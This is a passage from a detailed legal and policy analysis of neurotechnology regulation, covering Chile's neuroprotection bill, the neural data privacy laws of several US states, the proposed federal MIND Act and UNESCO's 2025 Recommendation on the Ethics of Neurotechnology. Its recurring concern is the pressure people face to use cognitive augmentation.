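| Consent | No intervention without the person's free and express consent, even in medicine | Written and revocable consent, which a legal representative may give if necessary |
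| Neural data | Same rules as tissue from a living donor | Confidential by default, and sensitive under the data protection law |
| Sellers' liability | No special rule | Liability without proof of fault |
| Access | Equal access among the bill's subjects | The state looks after access "without arbitrary discrimination" |

The change to the consent rule addressed a serious criticism. Marzuca Abumohor reports that, according to Ruiz and other Chilean scholars, the original ban would have stopped doctors from monitoring the brains of patients who could not consent, such as some elderly people under anaesthesia. Chile already had a similar absolute rule for research on patients with mental disabilities who cannot express their wishes. The critics said this rule had sharply reduced clinical studies of these patients' illnesses. The Senate's text allows someone else to consent where the law provides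 for it, and refers treatment and research to the existing statutes on each.

The definition determines how much augmentation the bill covers. An "indirect" connection with the nervous system could arguably have included a phone screen, which acts on the brain through the eyes. The committee dropped the distinction between direct and indirect connections, but some of its advisers wanted the widest possible definition, and the Senate's text does not require a direct connection. Software that controls a stimulator or interprets an EEG signal should fall under the bill as part of the device, but an AI assistant on an ordinary laptop almost certainly would not, because it changes brain activity only as any conversation does. A definition broad enough to include that kind of effect would also require the health agency to register televisions.

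The change from "nervous system" to "central nervous system" makes it unclear whether the bill covers some devices, such as those that stimulate the vagus nerve through the ear to change activity in the brain. The committee also deleted a separate definition of brain-computer interfaces as redundant. That definition had included systems that improve the nervous system's natural response, and without it the Senate's text does not mention augmentation.

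### Brain devices under health law

Yuste urged the committee to extend the medical model from implants to devices outside the skull. According to Reche Tello, Yuste saw the lack of rules for such devices as the main problem and thought that health law and organ transplant law would solve much of it. The bill as introduced treated neural activity and data like organs, placing them under the Sanitary Code's rules on tissue from living donors. Chile punishes people who supply their own organs for profit, so a strict application of the analogy might have stopped the owner of a headband from selling her neural recordings or trading them for a discount.

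The Senate dropped the organ rules but kept health regulation. Under its text, the Public Health Institute would have to register all neurotechnologies, including those for games or augmentation, before they are used on people. At present, regulation depends on the maker's stated purpose. After the Supreme Court sent Emotiv's headset back to the authorities, the Institute concluded in 2024 that it was not a medical device, because the company offered it for research and personal use. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* describes this as a gap in supervision. The bill would fill at least part of that gap by requiring registration of headsets for personal use too.

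Registration must help guarantee a neurotechnology's "quality, effectiveness and safety". Effectiveness is the most useful of these for easing competitive pressure, and the Supreme Court had not asked for it to be assessed in the Emotiv case. But the Senate's text leaves the requirements to a later regulation. A headband might also be effective for relaxation without improving cognition. Girardi wanted the register to list uses as well as instruments, with conditions and contraindications for each use. The Institute could then register a headband for relaxation and refuse to register it for concentration.

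Donoso suggested consumer law for games and other commercial products. María Isabel Cornejo-Plaza, who also advised the committee, warned that consumer law would not cover cognitive enhancement. Reche Tello, on the other hand, objects that medical protocols will be hard to apply to devices that people buy for leisure. Unlike a clinic, an online shop has little chance to explain the risks or watch for side effects.

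The medical model may also make devices more expensive. Under the Senate's text, producers, suppliers and anyone who administers a neurotechnology to a consumer are liable for the harm it causes, even if they were not negligent. José Francisco Uzal, head of the science ministry's legal division, warned that this would raise prices and could restrict access. The law professor Carlos Amunátegui replied that strict liability had not stopped the aviation industry from developing, and that companies could insure themselves. His reply addresses whether the industry would develop, but not whether prices would rise, because customers end up paying for the insurance.

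### Limits on what a person may consent to

Under the bill, adults would be "free to use any type of permitted neurotechnology". This comes close to the positive side of cognitive liberty, which Ienca and Andorno had left out of their list. Anyone using a neurotechnology on another person would need that person's written consent, on a form that gives the available evidence about the technology's effects. The neuroscientist Pedro Maldonado told the committee that scientists don't always know every risk of an intervention in the nervous system, so no consent form could list them all.

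Some of the bill's limits would apply even to willing users. A neurotechnology must be "essentially reversible" unless its use is therapeutic, so a patient could have a permanent implant, but a healthy person who wanted one for augmentation probably could not. Read strictly, the rule would even exclude successful training with brain stimulation, which is meant to leave a lasting improvement. The article allows for some lasting effects, provided the user learns about them in time.

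The health authority could also restrict or ban neurotechnologies that impair fundamental rights. The bill's examples include influencing behaviour without consent, exploiting vulnerable groups, and harming the brain's ability to adapt, especially in children. This provision is the bill's closest match to the limits on use that the *Nature* group requested in 2017. The authority isn't limited to these examples, so it might be able to ban stimulators in schools.

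The authority would find it harder to use the power against competitive pressure between adults, because it would have to explain which fundamental right the pressure impairs. An employer who used a stimulator on a worker would need her written consent, which she could withdraw. But a worker who buys one to keep up with her colleagues is using a permitted neurotechnology. The criminal provisions would not help her either, because they punish acts such as secretly altering a person's will or preventing someone from voting.

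### Six years in Congress

The Senate approved both proposals in principle in December 2020. Its committee on future challenges met twelve times between April and December 2021 to revise the bill, and discussed objections to every article. Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini date the Senate's unanimous approval to December 2021 in *On pharmacological neuroenhancement as part of the new neurorights' pioneering legislation* (2023). The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies. Marzuca Abumohor described it as stalled in 2023.

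In April 2026, the Chamber's committee on the future and science was still hearing presentations on the bill. Stanford Law School reports that the committee had scheduled another session with experts, including Yuste, for mid-April. In July, the same committee approved in principle three bills to protect children online, according to CNN Chile's *¿Fin a la adicción a las redes sociales?* (2026). One of their aims is to apply the constitutional protection of brain activity to minors. It is unclear whether the neuroprotection bill was one of the three, so its exact status in December 2026 is uncertain. If it was, it still needed a detailed committee vote and the full Chamber's approval.

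Uncertainty about the constitution probably contributed to the delay. In September 2022, Chileans voted on a new constitution that did not include neurorights. Huerta Miranda and Castaño Bedoya, in *Neuroderechos en Chile, entendido como el derecho a seguir siendo humanos*, pointed out that approving it would have cancelled the 2021 amendment. Voters rejected it, and in 2023 a commission of experts proposed keeping the amendment's wording in a second draft, which voters also rejected. For about two years, deputies could not be sure that the clause they were asked to implement would survive.

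Chilean scholars also disagreed about the bill's substance. Some thought Congress was acting in haste, without a clear idea of what it wanted to protect, while others welcomed a short framework that Congress could improve later. The bill lost its most active Senate sponsor when Girardi left office in 2022. None of this fully explains the delay since 2023, although the expert hearings in 2026 suggest that deputies still considered basic questions open.

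### What would a right of fair access require?

Amunátegui told the committee that the introduced bill went beyond the constitutional amendment because it also dealt with equal access to neurotechnologies. The Senate's text keeps a version of the access provision, under which the state "shall look after" both the development of neurotechnologies that promote human wellbeing and access to advances in the field without arbitrary discrimination.

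A clinic that turned women away would clearly discriminate arbitrarily, but a company that charged everyone the same high price probably would not, even though many people could not pay. The bill names no agency responsible for access, provides no money for it, and gives no individual a claim to any particular device. Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini found no article in the bill that secures a right to augmentation, and no such right anywhere else in the world.

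They also show that "equity" is unclear, since it could mean equal information, a subsidy, or priority for people who need augmentation because of a mental condition or a demanding job. The next table adds two more meanings, non-discrimination and provision for everyone, and sets out what each would involve.

| Meaning of fair access | Who owes what to whom | Cost to the state | Likely effect on competitive pressure |
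|---|---|---|---|
| No arbitrary discrimination | The state prevents unfair exclusion of buyers | Enforcement | Little change |
| Equal information | The state or the seller gives everyone reliable evidence | Testing and publication | Lower if the device does little, higher if it works well |
| Subsidy | The state helps people who cannot afford a device | Part of the price for each user | Spreads to people who could not buy before |
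| Priority by need or job | The state or an employer supplies selected groups | Depends on the size of the groups | Concentrated in the chosen occupations |
| Provision for all | The state supplies everyone who asks | Full price for each user, plus follow-up care | Spreads most widely |

Neither the Senate's text nor Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini estimate the cost. As an illustration, if a million people each received a 300-dollar device that lasted three years, the equipment alone would cost 100 million dollars a year. Implants would cost far more because they require surgery and long-term care. Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini ask who would pay if augmentation left a healthy person disabled, and whether users should have to insure themselves. The bill's strict liability would make companies pay some of that cost, except where the user caused the harm or used the device for a purpose for which it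 was not authorised.

### Devices without drugs

Drugs such as methylphenidate, which doctors usually prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil are cheaper and easier to use than brain stimulators. Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini consider drugs the most widespread form of augmentation. They argue that the bill's definition neither includes nor excludes drugs, and warn that a court might therefore treat access to them as part of the proposed neuroright. Chilean medicines law does not provide for healthy people using such drugs to perform better.

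The drafting history makes the exclusion of drugs clearer than Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini suggest. The definition in the bill as introduced covered only "non-pharmacological" devices and methods. The committee removed that word, but Yuste explained that the bill left drugs out because the Sanitary Code already covered them. The Senate's wording also refers to devices or instruments that connect to the central nervous system, which is a poor description of a pill. A court that read the text with Yuste's explanation would probably find that the bill excludes drugs. An express exclusion would settle the matter, like the one in a 2022 British proposal that Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini recommend as an example of clarity.

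Excluding drugs would also make fair access rather odd, since a student might have a claim to a stimulator with a small average benefit but not to the drugs her classmates were most likely to use. Including them would bring the right closer to what people use, but the state would then be promoting substances that can cause insomnia, anxiety or addiction. If the bill excludes enhancing drugs, Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini prefer separate rules for them that distinguish by purpose, activity and age. That seems sensible, particularly because strict rules for devices alone could lead some people to take pills instead.

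### The dispute over equal access

Supporters of fair access want to prevent a lasting divide. If only wealthy people could buy a substantial mental advantage, they could use it to get better jobs and then pay for the next improvement. Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini describe the fear of an enhanced elite that could control and exploit everyone else. They also discuss Ienca's argument that access is a condition of positive cognitive liberty, since a person who cannot afford augmentation has no real choice about it.

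Opponents can reply that this divide is still hypothetical and that a right to augmentation may be a poor way to prevent it. Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini quote Diego Borbón and colleagues, who argue that state support would create new social norms and that people would then accept augmentation because of social pressure, which would conflict with the neuroright to free will.

In the two-worker example, a subsidy raises the worker who could not afford the device from 20 to 40, which removes the inequality. Both workers still face pressure to adopt the device, because each gains by doing so whatever the other does.

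Supporters have a good answer, because the poorer worker in the same example is better off with 40 than with 20. Withholding the subsidy would spare him the choice but leave him further behind. The objection is therefore strongest against subsidies with no limits on use, and weaker against access itself.

Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini ask whether the state should pay for "sumptuary choices", and worry that supporting augmentation could overshadow more urgent treatment. A supporter could answer that the state should help only people whose abilities fall below some threshold. That would cost less, and the idea has some scientific support from the home stimulation study, in which only low scorers benefited. But someone would have to set the threshold, and the closer it was to illness, the more the policy would resemble ordinary health care.

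Huerta Miranda and Castaño Bedoya would limit neurotechnology to restoring health. They want equal access to its benefits but reject uses that alter average human nature, including increasing a healthy person's mental capacity. If everyone obeyed such a rule, it would prevent both the divide and the pressure. But people could hide their use, as the *Nature* group warned in 2017. "Average" is also an awkward standard, because a healthy person with a poor memory could improve it considerably and still be below average.

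Present devices often provide little benefit, which weakens the case for subsidizing them now. Supporters can reply that Congress should settle the principle before powerful devices arrive, because once they do, companies and early users will have more to lose from regulation. Congress could accommodate both points through the bill's effectiveness requirement, by postponing subsidies until the Public Health Institute had registered a device as effective for augmentation. This would cost little today because few devices would qualify. Once one did, Congress would also need to decide where people may use it, or the subsidy would bring more people into the competition.

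## Neural data privacy laws in US states

While Chile's bill was pending in the Chilean Congress, Colorado and California passed much shorter laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut did so in 2025. Each state added data from the nervous system to an existing privacy statute, so companies must treat a brain recording much as they treat other sensitive information, such as genetic data. None of the states attempted a full code for neurotechnology, as Chile's senators had. Their laws don't require companies to register devices such as headbands or show that they work.

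### Why legislators chose privacy law

The legislators wanted to close a gap in health privacy law. The main federal statute, HIPAA, binds hospitals, health insurers and the companies that work for them. It protects a recording of a patient's brain activity made by a clinic, but not the same recording made by a consumer at home with a headband. The findings in the Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025) describe noninvasive devices outside medicine as consumer products that "operate without regulation or data protection standards". Colorado's legislature found a similar gap, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

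Montana's law relies mainly on consent to protect users, but its own findings give good reason to doubt that consent does so. A user cannot choose what a headband picks up, and even if she has consented to a narrow use, she is unlikely to understand what later software might decode from the data.

Senator Josh Becker, who introduced California's bill, feared that companies would build databases of millions of brain scans and use them to judge people's health or identify them against their will. In a statement printed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1223* (2024), he called the California Consumer Privacy Act a sturdy framework that needed only a few amendments. Voters had rewritten much of that act in 2020, and the legislature may amend it by a simple majority only if the change furthers the act's purpose. Adding a category of protected data plainly does, so the act was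 also convenient to amend.

The Neurorights Foundation, a non-profit that Yuste co-founded, sponsored the California bill. Yuste also spoke for Colorado's bill before a Senate committee in March 2024, as the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB24-1058* (2024) records. These laws deal mainly with mental privacy, one of the five neurorights on his list.

The laws passed almost without opposition. The Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* lists votes totalling 517 in favour and 19 against across the eight chambers. Seventeen of the votes against came from Connecticut, where the definition of neural data is one sentence in an 80-page act that also regulates lottery licences and sports betting, so those legislators may have been objecting to other parts of the act.

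The bills' narrow scope helps to explain this unity. They do not cover conclusions drawn from nonneural sensors, and the Foundation advises other states not to cover them either. It reports that all four states considered including them and decided against it, and that different corporate interests are ready to resist regulation of each kind of sensor data.

### What counts as neural data

*Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* (Mathews, 2025) and *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compare the four laws in detail. Mathews is a partner at the law firm Cooley, and Victory wrote for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The table combines their comparisons with the wording of the laws.

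| | Colorado HB 24-1058 | California SB 1223 | Montana SB 163 | Connecticut SB 1295 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 7 August 2024 | 1 January 2025 | 1 October 2025 | 1 July 2026 |
| Neural data | Information from measuring the nervous system that a device can process | Information from measuring the nervous system | Information that neurotechnology captures, that comes from measuring the nervous system, or that is associated with neural activity | Any information from measuring the central nervous system |
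| Peripheral nervous system | Included | Included | Included | Not included |
| Data inferred from nonneural information | Not mentioned | Excluded | Excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation | Not mentioned |
| Consent | Opt-in | Opt-out, by a right to limit use | Opt-in, with separate consents | Opt-in |
| Who must comply | Disputed for small companies | For-profit businesses above certain thresholds | Genetic testing companies and users of genetic data, perhaps others | Anyone who processes consumers' sensitive data, with exceptions |
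| Employees | Exempt | Protected | Protected | Exempt |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and privacy agency; individuals after data breaches | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the network of nerves that connects them to the rest of the body. Facebook bought a start-up to develop a wristband that reads nerve signals on their way to the hand. Because of the difference between the two systems, those signals would count as neural data in California but probably not in Connecticut. Victory doubts that anyone can fully separate data from the two systems. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Privacy and Protection* (2026) revises the state's privacy statute again but keeps its definition of neural data word for word.

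California's legislators also had to decide how indirect a measurement could be and still count as neural data. Even EEG detects the effects of neurons' activity from outside the skull, and some brain scanners measure blood flow. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 1223* (2024) treats these measurements as neural, but pupil dilation, movement and breathing as nonneural. Chile's constitutional clause needs a similar limit, since all behaviour involves the nervous system, but it leaves judges to set one.

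Colorado defines neural data broadly but protects it as a kind of "biological data", which the Colorado General Assembly's *Protect Privacy of Biological Data* (2024) limits to data used or intended "for identification purposes". Companies do not currently use brain signals to identify their customers, so Victory doubts that the law covers many consumer devices, if any. Hunton's *Colorado Amends Privacy Act with H.B. 1058* points out that the definition of neural data contains no such condition. Limiting the law to identification follows the structure of the text more closely, but a broader reading fits the legislature's concern about what brain data reveals. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims considers the question unresolved.

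Montana's law has a more basic problem, because the legislature added "neurotechnology data" to a law on genetic testing without changing the definition of the companies that must comply. An "entity" is still an organisation that sells genetic tests to consumers or that collects, uses or analyses genetic data. Most makers of neural headbands do neither. Mathews nevertheless reads the law as applying to anyone who handles Montanans' neural data. The statute's wording gives this reading some support, since its definitions apply "unless the context clearly indicates otherwise". The legislature's findings are about unregulated headsets, so a judge could decide that the context does indicate otherwise. A company could reply that the legislature amended the same list of definitions but didn't change the definition of "entity".

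The California law may not cover small companies. According to *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (Spivack and Victory, 2025), it applies to companies with annual revenue above 25 million dollars, data on 100,000 residents or households, or half of their revenue from selling personal information. A start-up with a few thousand customers might meet none of these thresholds. Spivack and Victory give similar thresholds for Colorado, based on the number of people whose data a company handles, but Mathews finds that none apply to neural data.

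### One headband in four states

Suppose an employer supplies a worker with an EEG headband, which she wears at her desk. The company that makes the headband stores the raw signal, calculates a "focus score" from it and sells the score to the employer. The table shows what each law probably requires.

| State | Raw signal | Focus score sold to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Nothing, because workforce data is exempt | Nothing, for the same reason |
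| California | Notice, and a right to limit use | Notice, and rights to limit use and opt out of sale |
| Montana | Express consent, if the company is an "entity" | Express consent to the sale and to disclosure to the employer, on the same condition |
| Connecticut | Nothing, because workforce data is exempt | Nothing, for the same reason |

The states with opt-in consent and a workforce exemption therefore protect this worker less than California does, even though California's consent rule is the weakest of the four. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025) exempts data about employees and job applicants if companies collect and use it "within the context of that role". The act also lets consumers question some automated decisions about employment opportunities, but this right would rarely help an applicant who wore a headband at an interview because of the exemption.

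In California, the company must tell the worker what it collects, why, and how long it will keep the data, but it does not need her permission to record her. Stricter rules for sensitive information apply only if a business uses it to infer a person's characteristics, which is what calculating a focus score involves. The worker can then limit the company to uses that an average customer would expect. This may not help much if the product is a monitoring service, because its customers expect it to send scores to employers. Her right to opt out of the sale of her data is clearer, but a company that processes the data for her employer could argue that it is not selling anything. She would then have to take her request to her employer.

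The score itself probably counts as neural data in California. The law excludes information "inferred from nonneural information", and there would be little need for this exclusion if inferences never counted. The exclusion doesn't cover a score inferred from a brain signal. Even if a court disagreed, California's privacy act treats inferences about someone's psychological trends, abilities or aptitudes as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile, so the worker could still ask to see the score and opt out of its sale.

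Montana has the strictest rule, if it applies. The company would need the worker's consent to collect the signal, and further consent to sell the score or pass it to a named third party. A separate provision forbids disclosing her neurotechnology data to "any employer of the consumer" without her express consent. The score should count as neurotechnology data because the definition includes data "associated with neural activity". These provisions do not stop an employer from asking for consent or from thinking less of someone who refuses.

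If the worker instead bought the headband herself, she would be an ordinary consumer under Connecticut law, and the headband company would need her consent to process or sell her neural data. Accepting general terms of use would not count as consent, just as accepting Emotiv's terms did not count as consent to research in Chile. But recordings made at work might still be exempt if her employer used them to manage her.

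A Connecticut company could also argue that the score is not neural data. The act protects genetic and biometric data together with "information derived therefrom", but does not add those words to neural data. The counterargument is that "any information" generated by measuring the brain is broad enough to include a score. If the company won, the worker would have less control over the score, which is what her employer wants, than over the raw signal. The company could sell the score until she opted out, but would still need her consent before selling the signal.

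In Colorado, the protection for a worker who bought her own headband would depend on how the dispute over identification is resolved. On the wide reading, the headband company would need her consent and would have to renew it if she had not dealt with the company for 24 months. On the narrow reading, her recordings would be ordinary personal data, which the company could sell until she objected. State rules also require consent for some sensitive inferences, but a concentration score may not be sensitive enough to count.

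### Enforcement

The main legal surveys list no enforcement actions under the neural data provisions of these four laws. This is weak evidence that regulators have been inactive, because most of the surveys date from 2025 or early 2026, Connecticut's law took effect only in July 2026, and regulators can investigate without announcing it.

In these states, a worker who objects to a focus score generally has to persuade a public authority to act, whereas Girardi could take his own complaint about Emotiv to court in Chile. Mathews lists one exception, a right to sue in California after a data breach, but it would not cover a deliberate sale of the data.

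### Objections to the patchwork

A company that sells the same headband in all four states has to follow four sets of rules. Bass, Berry & Sims warn that the differences could burden businesses unduly and limit the laws' usefulness. Mathews suggests that companies build one consent process that meets Montana's rules and add the notices that other states require. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026) similarly argues that many of the required controls already exist in ordinary privacy programmes. These points fairly answer the concern about cost, but they depend on companies choosing to follow the strictest rule, which a worker in a state with a weaker law cannot make them do.

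Industry groups also criticized the definition. TechNet, a technology trade association, told California's legislators that including peripheral nerves could make mouse movements sensitive data and discourage safety systems that detect tired drivers. The exclusion for inferences from nonneural information addresses much of this objection. TechNet also argued that peripheral signals cannot reveal thoughts, and that many scientists doubt that even brain activity will let anyone decode complex thoughts.

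The Assembly committee's analysis describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Texas at Austin recorded a person's brain activity during 16 hours of spoken stories, then trained a model on the recordings and the text. When people later watched silent films, the model produced text that often described the events accurately. This required a functional MRI scanner and long training on the individual, so the experiment does not show that a headband can do anything similar. It does give legislators a reason to prepare for better devices.

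Victory objects more fundamentally that laws on neural data encourage people to think brain signals are unlike all other personal information, even though heart rate, breathing and speech can reveal the same emotions. Mathews adds that the laws can reach too far by regulating a device that measures nerve activity without drawing any conclusion about the wearer's mind. Both suggest that lawmakers concentrate on how companies use such information. The law would then regulate a worker's focus score because of what the employer does with it, even if the score came from a webcam or typing.

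The Neurorights Foundation replies that nonneural sensor data is much less sensitive and needs its own rules. It cites the American Medical Association, whose policy-making body resolved in June 2025 to oppose any wider definition of neural data. Separate rules may be sensible, since a camera and an implant raise different problems. The claim about sensitivity is less convincing for a focus score, which can keep a worker from being promoted whether or not it comes from neural data.

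Montana's bill also changed the state's genetic privacy law to let people volunteer for medical studies, according to Privacy Daily's *Montana Could Soon Be 3rd State with Neural Data Privacy Law* (2025). People who join a clinical trial with written consent lose the usual rights to see and delete their data. They give up a good deal of control, but a trial is less reliable if participants can remove their results.

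### The bills of 2026

Cooley (2026) counted nine bills on neural data introduced in six states in the first six weeks of 2026. By mid-2026, Vermont was the only new state with a law. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026) put the total at five states, with a Delaware bill awaiting the governor's decision. It is uncertain whether that bill became law.

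Vermont passed two relevant acts. Governor Phil Scott approved H.814 on 18 May, as LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) records. The Vermont General Assembly's *No. 101* (2026) recognises rights to neural data privacy, freedom of thought and nondiscrimination in the development and application of neurotechnologies. It also recognises rights to change one's mind about using neurotechnology and to be protected from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity. These rights are much closer to the scholars' lists of neurorights than anything in the four earlier laws.

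But H.814 may have little practical force. DRM's *Data Privacy, Technology and AI* describes it as a "statement of neurological rights". As introduced, the bill also prohibited using a brain-computer interface to bypass a person's conscious decisions without specific written consent, but it is unclear whether that rule survived. Unless the bill imposes duties and names an enforcer, the rights would mainly guide courts and later legislators.

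The other act, S.71, is a general privacy law that takes effect on 1 January 2028. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) explains that the act defines neural data as Connecticut does and can apply to a start-up with data on as few as 3,000 consumers. The attorney general alone will enforce it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*.

Alabama's HB 263 originally applied to any business that held biological or neural data, but the version in the Alabama Legislature's *HB263* (2026) covers only health and fitness apps. The bill crossed to the second chamber in February and was in committee on 11 March, the last step recorded in BillTrack50's *AL HB263* (2026).

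Three bills from Illinois and California went beyond consumer privacy. None appears to have become law by mid-2026, and their later status is uncertain.

Illinois SB 2994 would forbid employers to request neurotechnology data, rely on it in employment decisions, or require anyone to use neurotechnology as a condition of "employment, compensation or benefit". It copies much of Montana's text but corrects the definition of "entity" to include companies that sell neurotechnology to consumers. Workers could sue for at least $2,500 over a negligent violation and $15,000 over an intentional or reckless one.

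California AB 1883 would prohibit employers from using surveillance tools that collect neural data. Unlike Montana's law, the bill would prohibit these tools even with the worker's consent. Penalties could reach $500 per employee for each violation, and workers could sue.

Illinois HB 5179 would require companies to disclose the health and safety risks of "neural devices", which include devices that restore or improve the nervous system's responses. The definition covers many implants and stimulators, but it might not cover a headband that only records, because the device must be capable of modifying those responses.

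An earlier bill in Minnesota, SF 1240, would recognise "cognitive liberty" and restrict companies' use of brain-computer interfaces to bypass conscious decisions. The bill shows that state legislators know of neurorights beyond data privacy, though the laws they have passed mostly concern data.

### The federal MIND Act

No federal law deals specifically with neural data. Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, in 2025. According to Bass, Berry & Sims, the bill would give the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, $10 million for a year of consultation with other agencies and experts on whether existing law is adequate.

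The act would therefore start an inquiry but would not itself give the worker with the headband any new right. Congress does not appear to have passed it. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the senators will have to reintroduce it.

### Data protection and the pressure to augment

None of the four state laws limits an employer's power to require workers to use a device, guarantees access to augmentation, or addresses the advantage that users gain over others. Montana's law comes closest to the subject because its definition of neurotechnology includes "mental augmentation", meaning improving cognition and behaviour by recording or manipulating neural activity. The Neurorights Foundation calls this the first US legislation to address the issue. But the phrase only helps to identify which devices' data the law protects, and no duty in the law depends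 on whether a device augments anyone.

The American Academy of Neurology and the California Medical Association, which both supported California's neural data law, listed better cognitive abilities among neurotechnology's promised benefits and asked the state to protect the data. The law affects a hesitant worker in the same way as the privacy rule in the example of the two competing workers.

Requiring consent can itself put pressure on workers to share their scores. Suppose four workers have focus scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30, and the company may give a score to the employer only if the worker agrees. If all four refuse, the employer can only assume the average, 60, for each. The worker with 90 gains by sharing. The remaining three then average 50, so the worker with 70 gains by sharing too, and after that the worker with 50 does. The last worker has kept her score private, but the employer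 can tell that it is the lowest. Economists call this unravelling. It happens only if the employer believes the scores, but they need not be accurate.

Montana's consent rule would not prevent this, because three of the workers agree willingly. California's law helps somewhat, because it forbids businesses to discriminate against people who exercise their privacy rights. An employer covered by the law could not lawfully punish a worker for opting out of the sale of her score, but it could still promote a colleague for better work, even if a device made that work possible.

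Illinois SB 2994 would stop the unravelling by forbidding employers to base decisions on the scores. It would also go further than a ban on compulsory use, because an employer could not reserve a bonus for people who wear the headband. California's AB 1883 would prevent employers from using the headband, but would not cover a stimulator that delivers current but records nothing. Neither bill would affect a worker who privately buys a stimulator, performs better and wins the promotion.

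The laws have a similarly limited effect on AI-mediated augmentation. Software that interprets a headband's signal handles neural data, so the rules on consent or use can apply to it. Connecticut also requires companies to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models, the technology behind AI assistants. But AI assistants don't need neural data, so these laws don't reduce the pressure to use them.

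## UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology

Under the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025, governments should prohibit direct or indirect pressure on anyone to use neurotechnology for enhancement. Neither Chile's amendment nor the US state laws in force address such pressure. The Recommendation does not bind governments, however, and "indirect pressure" could mean several things.

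### What a Recommendation requires of states

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, uses recommendations to set common standards that governments can write into their own law. Global Issues' *Mind over machine* (2025), a reprinted UN News story, describes a recommendation as non-binding guidance that can form the basis of national policies. A worker cannot sue her employer for breaching a recommendation, and UNESCO cannot fine a government for ignoring one.

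The fullest public guide to the text is *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, a brochure by the UK, Canadian and German National Commissions for UNESCO. The brochure says the Recommendation "prohibits" coercion and "demands" voluntary use at work. These verbs are shorthand, because only national law can impose such prohibitions.

UNESCO's constitution binds member states to two procedural duties, which a government can meet without changing its laws. Each state must submit a new recommendation to its competent authorities within a year of the end of the session that adopted it, and must report on what it has done. For this recommendation, the year ended in November 2026.

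Non-binding texts sometimes acquire legal force indirectly. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the Recommendation could become a starting point for binding legislation, or authorities could cite it when they enforce existing privacy law. The blog adds that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act. The Emotiv case is a more direct precedent. Chile's Supreme Court cited UNESCO's declaration on bioethics, which is also non-binding, when it decided that an authority must examine the headset.

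### From the expert group to Samarkand

UNESCO's General Conference, in which all member states vote, ordered work on the Recommendation in November 2023. A group of 24 experts first met in April 2024, according to a timeline in *UNESCO Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, by the UNESCO official Feinholz. The French scientist Hervé Chneiweiss and the American professor Nita Farahany chaired the group. Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology*, which reprints UNESCO's press release, reports more than 8,000 outside contributions. The group finished a first draft in August, and UNESCO sent it to governments on 23 September, asking for comments by the end of the year.

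Comments from Bulgaria (2024), marked as unofficial, called for the draft to give more attention to enhancement, predicting that the area would grow "tremendously and with substantial risks". They described the phrase "outside of the medical context" as hard to interpret and requested a clearer line between enhancement and treatment. They also criticized the hopes for "human flourishing" expressed in the draft as bordering on transhumanism (the movement to improve human beings by technology), and questioned whether vague rules would restrain companies that profit from people's wish to boost their health and well-being.

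From 12 to 16 May 2025, 160 experts from 80 countries negotiated the text. They expanded the part on enhancement, but it is unclear how far Bulgaria's comments influenced them. The General Conference then adopted the Recommendation in Samarkand, Uzbekistan. UN News dates the formal adoption to 5 November, but the National Commissions give 11 November and Covington 12 November. Smedley (2025), writing for the UK commission, says the Recommendation entered into force on 12 November.

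### What the negotiators changed

Paragraph 29 of UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2024) called for neurotechnology to promote freedom of thought, especially where "refusal to use the technology could lead to competitive disadvantage". A worker whose colleague has bought a stimulator faces this kind of competitive pressure. But the draft then listed force, threats, undisclosed access, manipulation and consent weakened by unequal power as examples of interference. These all involve one party acting on another, so they don't cover a colleague who simply performs better. The paragraph also gave governments no particular task.

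The draft addressed enhancement itself in a single paragraph (§157) near the end. That paragraph raised questions about equity, consent and autonomy, and asked states to ensure that their policies did not deepen inequality or lead to discrimination. An earlier sentence (§42) warned of unexpected damage to the nervous system.

The table compares the draft with summaries of the adopted text by Covington's lawyers and the National Commissions. Paragraph numbers differ because the negotiators rearranged the document.

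| Subject | First draft, 2024 | Adopted text, 2025, as summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to augment | Concern about competitive disadvantage (§29) | States should prohibit direct or indirect pressure to use enhancement |
| Forms of enhancement to ban | None named | Uses that undermine human dignity, identity or equal opportunity |
| Sorting of applications | None | Guidance on which are acceptable, forbidden or allowed under strict conditions |
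| Inequality | Enhancement policy should not deepen it (§157) | Much the same (§156) |
| Healthy children | Protection from coercion (§104) | Protection from coercion (§45, §121, §142) and no performance optimisation (§118) |
| Work | Voluntary use, with no penalty for opting out (§140) | Individual opt-in, plus consultation and co-decision with workers (§124) |

The adopted text is much firmer, since governments now have bans to enact and applications to sort. It may also be narrower, because neither summary mentions competitive disadvantage and the phrase may have been dropped in the negotiations. A ban on pressure is easier to turn into law than a concern about disadvantage, but it applies only when somebody exerts pressure.

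### Rules for the workplace

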